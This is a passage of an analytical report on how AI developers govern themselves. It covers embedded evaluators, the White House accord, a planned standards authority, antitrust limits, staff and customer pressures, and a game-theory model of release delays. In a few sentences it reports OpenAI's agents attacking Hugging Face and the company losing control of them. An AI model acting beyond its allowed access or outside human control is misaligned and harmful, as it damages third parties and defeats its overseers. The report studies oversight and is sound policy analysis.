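Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' access, but a bank doesn't choose its supervisors, and they have legal authority over it. Anthropic chose METR, which can embarrass the company but has no power to give it orders.

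Both of Anthropic's best-known evaluators have faced questions about their independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics point out that one of its funders, Open Philanthropy, was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Accenture, a consulting company, has a more direct conflict of interest because Anthropic pays for its evaluations. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic said the money should eventually come from a common pool or governments.

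On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on how independent such evaluators should be. It said, among other things, that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers. Accenture could find that condition hard to meet, since it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the external check more loosely, as a pledge to work with independent "auditors or evaluators". An auditor might only confirm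 that a company followed its own procedures, which is much less than METR is supposed to do.

The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also leaves each company to manage its own safety, which is probably why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign it weeks after arguing against a joint slowdown. The six signatures are therefore weak evidence of how cohesive the industry is.

In December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also signed the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. The nonprofit Ditchley Foundation drafted them.

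### A planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning something closer to a governing body. Hassabis had proposed a standards body with US government backing in July 2026. By late September, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies intended to set up a standards body without government oversight at the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

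The authority would write practical benchmarks for promises the companies had already made and help them test models before release. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the founders were still considering whether the authority should assess models itself. A US government centre already evaluates models, but people in the industry doubted that it had enough money or expertise.

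The companies' model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body, but federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join it. It can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A body founded by three AI companies would have none of these powers over Meta or xAI, and its own members could leave. Unless Congress made membership compulsory, it would be more like Responsible Care than FINRA.

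The table compares the main commitments as they stood in early December 2026.

| Commitment | Who checks compliance | Penalty for breaking it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Nobody from outside | None | In operation since March 2025 |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission | Fines under the AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR, with others in more limited roles | Bad publicity | METR's access began in October |
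| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Evaluators the company chooses | Bad publicity | Promised in September; terms under negotiation in October |
| White House accord | Auditors or evaluators each company chooses | None in law | Signed in September |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | Undecided | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |

### What antitrust law allows

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer may slow down on its own, because that involves no agreement. But if three developers promised one another not to release a more capable model for six months, their customers could no longer switch to whichever company would have released one first. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit what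 they sell, and a judge might treat the promise as such an agreement.

The developers could not defend the delay just by arguing that it made AI safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its rule against competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

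Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Similar reasoning should cover much of what the Frontier Model Forum does. Competitors may also write a common testing standard, as long as they don't use it to shut out rivals or to hide an agreement on release dates. They can also jointly ask the government to impose a slowdown.

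Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that doing so could look like "moat digging". The government had objected to competitors agreeing on dates before, when it sued carmakers in 1969 over pollution controls. In that case it accused the companies of delaying a safety measure, whereas AI developers would be delaying the product itself.

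Ferguson's suspicion has some basis. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies work on safety without giving up their commercial advantage. A slowdown that binds every developer could protect the leader from being overtaken. But, as with Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, a company sincerely concerned about safety would have asked for the same thing.

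### A first step or a substitute?

Amodei presents Anthropic's promises as a first step towards law. He first asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI systems may improve their successors. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz) notes that he also opposed broad preemption of state laws. Weeks earlier, critics had attacked Anthropic's draft bill for weakening those laws.

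Some legislators have already taken up the idea. On 10 November the Australian government said it would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluations and report incidents, under a new regulator. A parliamentary committee then recommended embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", the phrase Amodei had used, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The wording may have come from the developers' promises, but the intrusion into Australia's health statistics portal gave the government a stronger reason to act. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed powers that the government still lacked, including those to access models, have safety claims independently verified and stop a dangerous system.

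The argument that the promises are a substitute for regulation is stronger in the United States. Tam wrote in *United States* in November that the Trump administration had largely favoured voluntary safeguards, including the accord, and that bills in Congress to require safeguards had not become law. A government that doesn't want to regulate can point to the accord as evidence that it has acted. The companies could use the planned standards authority in the same way. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the developers first wanted federal oversight, then decided to go ahead without it.

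By December the commitments had not displaced any American law, and all the state laws remained. Seven weeks after the accord, Trahan's new summary of the FRONTIER Act described a bill that would let states keep stricter rules and give developers more duties. The election had probably influenced her more than the accord had, but six companies' promises of outside audits had not persuaded her to ask less of developers.

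## How competition for staff and customers affects AI developers' positions

A standards authority founded by three AI companies could not stop a member from releasing a model too early. The member might still hesitate if it expected to lose researchers or customers over an early release. But it could also lose them by moving too slowly, so competition can make a developer more or less cautious. Competition also affects whether developers stay united, both when they oppose a law and when they promise to slow down.

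### Why researchers have bargaining power

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and many of them work in California. Courts there do not enforce non-compete agreements, which in many other places stop employees from joining a competitor for months or years. A researcher in San Francisco can resign from OpenAI and start at Anthropic the following week, as long as she does not take OpenAI's trade secrets with her.

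AI companies spend heavily to keep their researchers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that pay packages for the most sought-after people reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. OpenAI gave retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that researchers also care about computing power and the freedom to pursue their own ideas. Some expect to lose their bargaining power once AI systems do more of the research, which gives them a reason to use that power now.

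Employees can also found a competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, reportedly because they thought it was scaling up its technology without sufficient safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, took about 20 of its employees to her new company, Thinking Machines Lab, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* By August 2026, four of that company's co-founders had left within a year. New companies struggle to match the cash that established ones offer (Fortune, 2026), so moving to a large competitor is usually the more realistic threat.

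Two sets of figures give some idea of how often researchers move. In 2025, the investment firm SignalFire calculated the share of each company's recent hires who had stayed. Zeki, a British data company, counted how many researchers and engineers each company hired for every one who left. Zeki's results appear in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

| Company | Recent hires who stayed (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires for each departure (Zeki) |
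|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

Zeki's measure favours companies that are growing fast. A company that loses 100 researchers a year scores 10 if it hires 1,000 and 2 if it hires 200. Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152 percent a year, compared with 27 percent at DeepMind. Zeki also relied on public information, so it may have missed some people. Still, it is hard to dismiss the fall in DeepMind's own ratio from about 12 to 2 in three years. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

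### What staff pressure has changed

OpenAI's employees used their bargaining power in November 2023, after the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was chief executive again by the end of the week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

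The OpenAI employees' threat to quit worked because it was credible and nearly all of them joined it, but it did not make the company more cautious. The founders had given the board power to overrule the company's commercial interests, and the employees showed that the board could not use that power against their wishes. Many of them also stood to profit from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt.

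Staff had less success with legislation. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Governor Newsom to sign California's SB 1047. He vetoed it, and the companies that opposed the bill did not change their positions. The letter showed Newsom that some staff disagreed with their companies' official positions, but the signatories were a small minority and were not threatening to resign.

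In February 2026, just after Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to a group campaigning for AI regulation, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told employees in a memo that OpenAI would not make similar donations, though they were free to support whomever they liked. Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that Lehane told CNN the company wanted to keep control of its political spending. OpenAI apparently thought its staff wanted an explanation, but the memo changed little, because Greg Brockman and several of OpenAI's investors were already funding Leading the Future. Employees' objections had a clearer effect that September, when Brockman dropped his planned second donation.

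The largest letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development in case that became necessary. They said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

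Altman said that OpenAI had helped to word the employees' open letter, so it was not simply a protest against their employers. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, but wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter did not commit any company to slow down, but it may have made it easier for Amodei and Altman to call for pacing in September, since they knew that many of their researchers would approve.

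Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state legislators. An OpenAI spokesperson said instead that the company's positions depended on how fast its technology was advancing. Other sources cited the political backlash against AI. OpenAI could also see by then that several states were going to regulate it anyway. Staff probably influenced the change, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

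The companies' tolerance has limits. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. If the allegation was true, the firings are weak evidence of how OpenAI treats dissent, but they may still have made other employees more careful about speaking publicly.

### When staff want to go faster

Not all researchers want a cautious employer. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people's reasons for leaving included better pay, shares in companies that were about to go public, and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Employees frustrated for that last reason want Google to catch up. Of the researchers leaving DeepMind, 21 percent went to Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a joint slowdown.

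Outsiders can also mistake disputes over research for disputes over safety. The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT* reports that Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, left in January 2026 after the company repeatedly refused him more computing power. He wanted to build models that keep learning after training, which is not a request for more caution. Around the same time, Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. People familiar with her departure said that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" job of protecting users who became emotionally attached to ChatGPT. Her move fits the idea that safety researchers prefer a more cautious company, but counts of departures do not distinguish it from Tworek's.

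A cautious company may also attract less cautious people as it succeeds. According to Axios, Amodei has worried about new employees joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. If a workforce grows by 152 percent in a year, at least 60 percent of the staff at the end of that year are new. The priorities of Anthropic's staff could therefore shift quite quickly, even if nobody changes their mind.

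### The cost of holding back alone

Customers give developers a reason to keep up with one another. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on important tests, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo telling them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, such as advertising and shopping agents. The postponed projects were commercial, but a company that moves staff and computing power this quickly when a competitor gets ahead will find it hard to delay a finished model for safety reasons.

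In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

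The new policy contains narrower promises about highly capable models, roughly those that could take over AI research:

- If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong case that the model will not cause a catastrophe.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay its own until its safeguards are as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

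These promises do not cover a close race against a careless competitor, when a company would be most tempted to take risks. In April Anthropic added that it might still pause in other circumstances, and the July version says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic therefore keeps the option to pause, but outsiders have no commitment to hold it to.

Anthropic's explanation is about danger to society, and the company acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. But Anthropic is also under heavy financial pressure to avoid a long pause, and most of that pressure would exist even if everyone at the company wanted to be careful. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its success depended largely on continuing to build the most advanced models. By the end of September 2026, it had committed to spend about $895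 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so losing customers to a faster competitor could quickly leave it short of money.

Developers can still stop for a while on their own. Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and OpenAI did not wait for Google or Anthropic to do the same. A short pause to fix a particular fault sets a company back much less than an indefinite one, and a company that has just lost control of its agents may lose more customers by carrying on than by pausing.

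### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, often called the Pentagon, shows what can happen when a customer rejects the limits one supplier sets. The company signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

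In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed it to restrict contractors' use of Claude too. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter urging their employers to resist the military's demands, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to take the work Anthropic had refused. The employees saw that the department could play the suppliers against each other, but they did not persuade it to withdraw its action against Anthropic.

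The courts disagreed about why the government had acted. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, finding that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy on AI safety, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In mid-November its challenge was undecided and federal contractors that relied on Claude still faced legal risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

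The contract was small, worth little more than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company was more worried about its other customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay buying its products, or not buy them at all, however the litigation ended.

Anthropic kept its limits anyway, so the threat of lost business does not always end a company's restraint. Anthropic's staff may have been one reason. According to Curi, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. The two kinds of competition therefore created opposing pressures, since giving in might have pleased a customer but angered employees whom other companies wanted to hire.

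### Safety as a selling point

Some customers may prefer a careful developer. A bank that gives an AI system access to its accounts wants some confidence that the system will not leak data or take unrequested actions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors its brand and finances could suffer if it failed to manage AI safety risks. In early 2026 Anthropic reportedly had 40 percent of the market for AI used by businesses, compared with OpenAI's 27 percent. Its reputation for safety may have contributed, but many businesses may have chosen Claude because it was good at writing software.

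A reputation for safety also attracts staff. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of that reputation, according to The State of AI, but resigned in September and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. People recruited on a promise to be careful can judge the company by that promise, and their complaints can damage its reputation.

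Customers have less reason to punish a developer for harm to outsiders, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Do supporters of regulation want to burden rivals?

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was frightening legislators into passing laws that would help it and hurt its competitors. Amodei replied in October that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense for the company. When Anthropic gave the $20 million, it said it wanted flexible rules that would let people benefit from AI while controlling the risks.

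The size of the burden is a better test than either side's description of its motives. If safety plans, reports and an annual audit cost each developer $10 million a year, Anthropic would have earned that much in less than two hours in the third quarter of 2026, and Google and Meta are far larger companies. The cost would matter most to a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's law, where it would be 2 percent of revenue, but such a company is unlikely to be the competitor Anthropic fears most. Disclosure and audit laws are therefore a weak way to hold back Anthropic's main rivals, and the company has lost the Trump administration's goodwill by supporting them.

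The charge is much more plausible for a compulsory slowdown, which could protect the leader's position but would also take away its chance to extend its lead.

Anthropic could also gain from supporting regulation without hurting anyone. If researchers and customers like a company that accepts rules, it may recruit and sell more easily even when the rules cost it as much as they cost its competitors. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives had to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, the researcher Molly White told NPR that the companies' political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition" between them. The month Anthropic announced its donation, it also ran a Super Bowl advertisement promoting its chatbot as ad-free, just before OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT. A company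 can believe in a political position and also use it to distinguish itself in much the same way.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, two companies are each deciding whether to delay a new model for more safety work. If neither delays, each gains 2 on a scale that combines profit and safety. If both delay, each gains 3, because they avoid a costly accident and neither falls behind. If only one delays, it gains nothing and its competitor gains 4 by taking its customers.

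Each company does better by not delaying, whatever the other does. It gains 4 instead of 3 if its competitor delays, and 2 instead of 0 if its competitor does not. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, neither company delays and both gain 2, although each would gain 3 if both delayed.

Now suppose a regulator imposes a fine worth 2.5 on any company that does not delay. A company that releases its model at once gains 1.5 if its competitor delays and loses 0.5 if its competitor does not. Delaying gives it 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, so each company does better by delaying and does not have to trust the other to do the same.

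Suppose instead that there is no fine, but researchers prefer the more cautious company. If only one company delays, researchers worth 1.5 leave its competitor to join it. The company that delayed then gains 1.5 instead of nothing, and the competitor gains 2.5 instead of 4. The table shows one company's result in each version.

| | Its choice | If the other delays | If the other does not |
|---|---|---|---|
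| No fine, no moves by staff | Delay | 3 | 0 |
| | Release | 4 | 2 |
| Fine of 2.5 | Delay | 3 | 0 |
| | Release | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Staff worth 1.5 move | Delay | 3 | 1.5 |
| | Release | 2.5 | 2 |

With staff moving, a company does better to delay if it expects the other to delay (3 rather than 2.5), and to release its model if it expects the other to release (2 rather than 1.5). With these numbers, delaying is worthwhile only if the company thinks the other is more likely than not to delay. Public promises and outside evaluators could then make a difference by giving each company some confidence about what the other will do. In the original version they would have made no difference, because a company would have released its model even if it were certain the other would delay.

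The result depends on how much the researchers are worth. If they are worth less than 1, a company still gains by releasing its model, whatever the other does. If they are worth more than 2, delaying is always better, as it is with the fine. If the researchers prefer the faster company, the fine of 2.5 is no longer enough, because a company that delayed alone would lose 1.5, but would lose only 0.5 by releasing its model and paying the fine. The fine would have to be more than 3.5 to make delaying the better choice in every case.

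Real developers face more than one competitor, including Chinese companies that few American researchers are likely to join. The example also includes only the companies' gains, but an accident that both considered an acceptable risk could harm other people.

### Why rivalry makes joint action harder

American doctors who broke with their medical society in the 1930s could lose access to hospitals and referrals from colleagues, whereas an AI researcher who criticises her employer may receive job offers from its competitors. A company that supports a safety law may also find it easier to recruit, and the trade group TechNet can do little to offset that benefit. These incentives make it harder for the industry to resist regulation together.

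Staff also make it harder for executives to keep to an agreed position. Policymakers complained to Curi that AI companies opposed a proposal at one moment and supported it at another. If OpenAI's leaders promised other companies that they would oppose a bill, their own researchers might make them change their minds. A promise to the government would be just as hard to keep.

A single holdout can do more damage to joint self-regulation than to joint lobbying. If one of five developers supports a law, the other four can keep lobbying against it and may still win. But a developer that refuses to join a slowdown can take customers from the other four, giving them more reason to abandon it. Nuclear operators avoided this problem in the 1980s because most of them had local monopolies. Antitrust law limits how far AI developers can penalise one another, and the threat of losing researchers is an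 unreliable substitute because not all researchers prefer the more cautious company.

Competition can still spread safety measures that don't make a company lose much business. When Altman matched Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators, OpenAI risked some embarrassment but did not have to delay a model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised to hold back a finished model for six months while its competitors continue.
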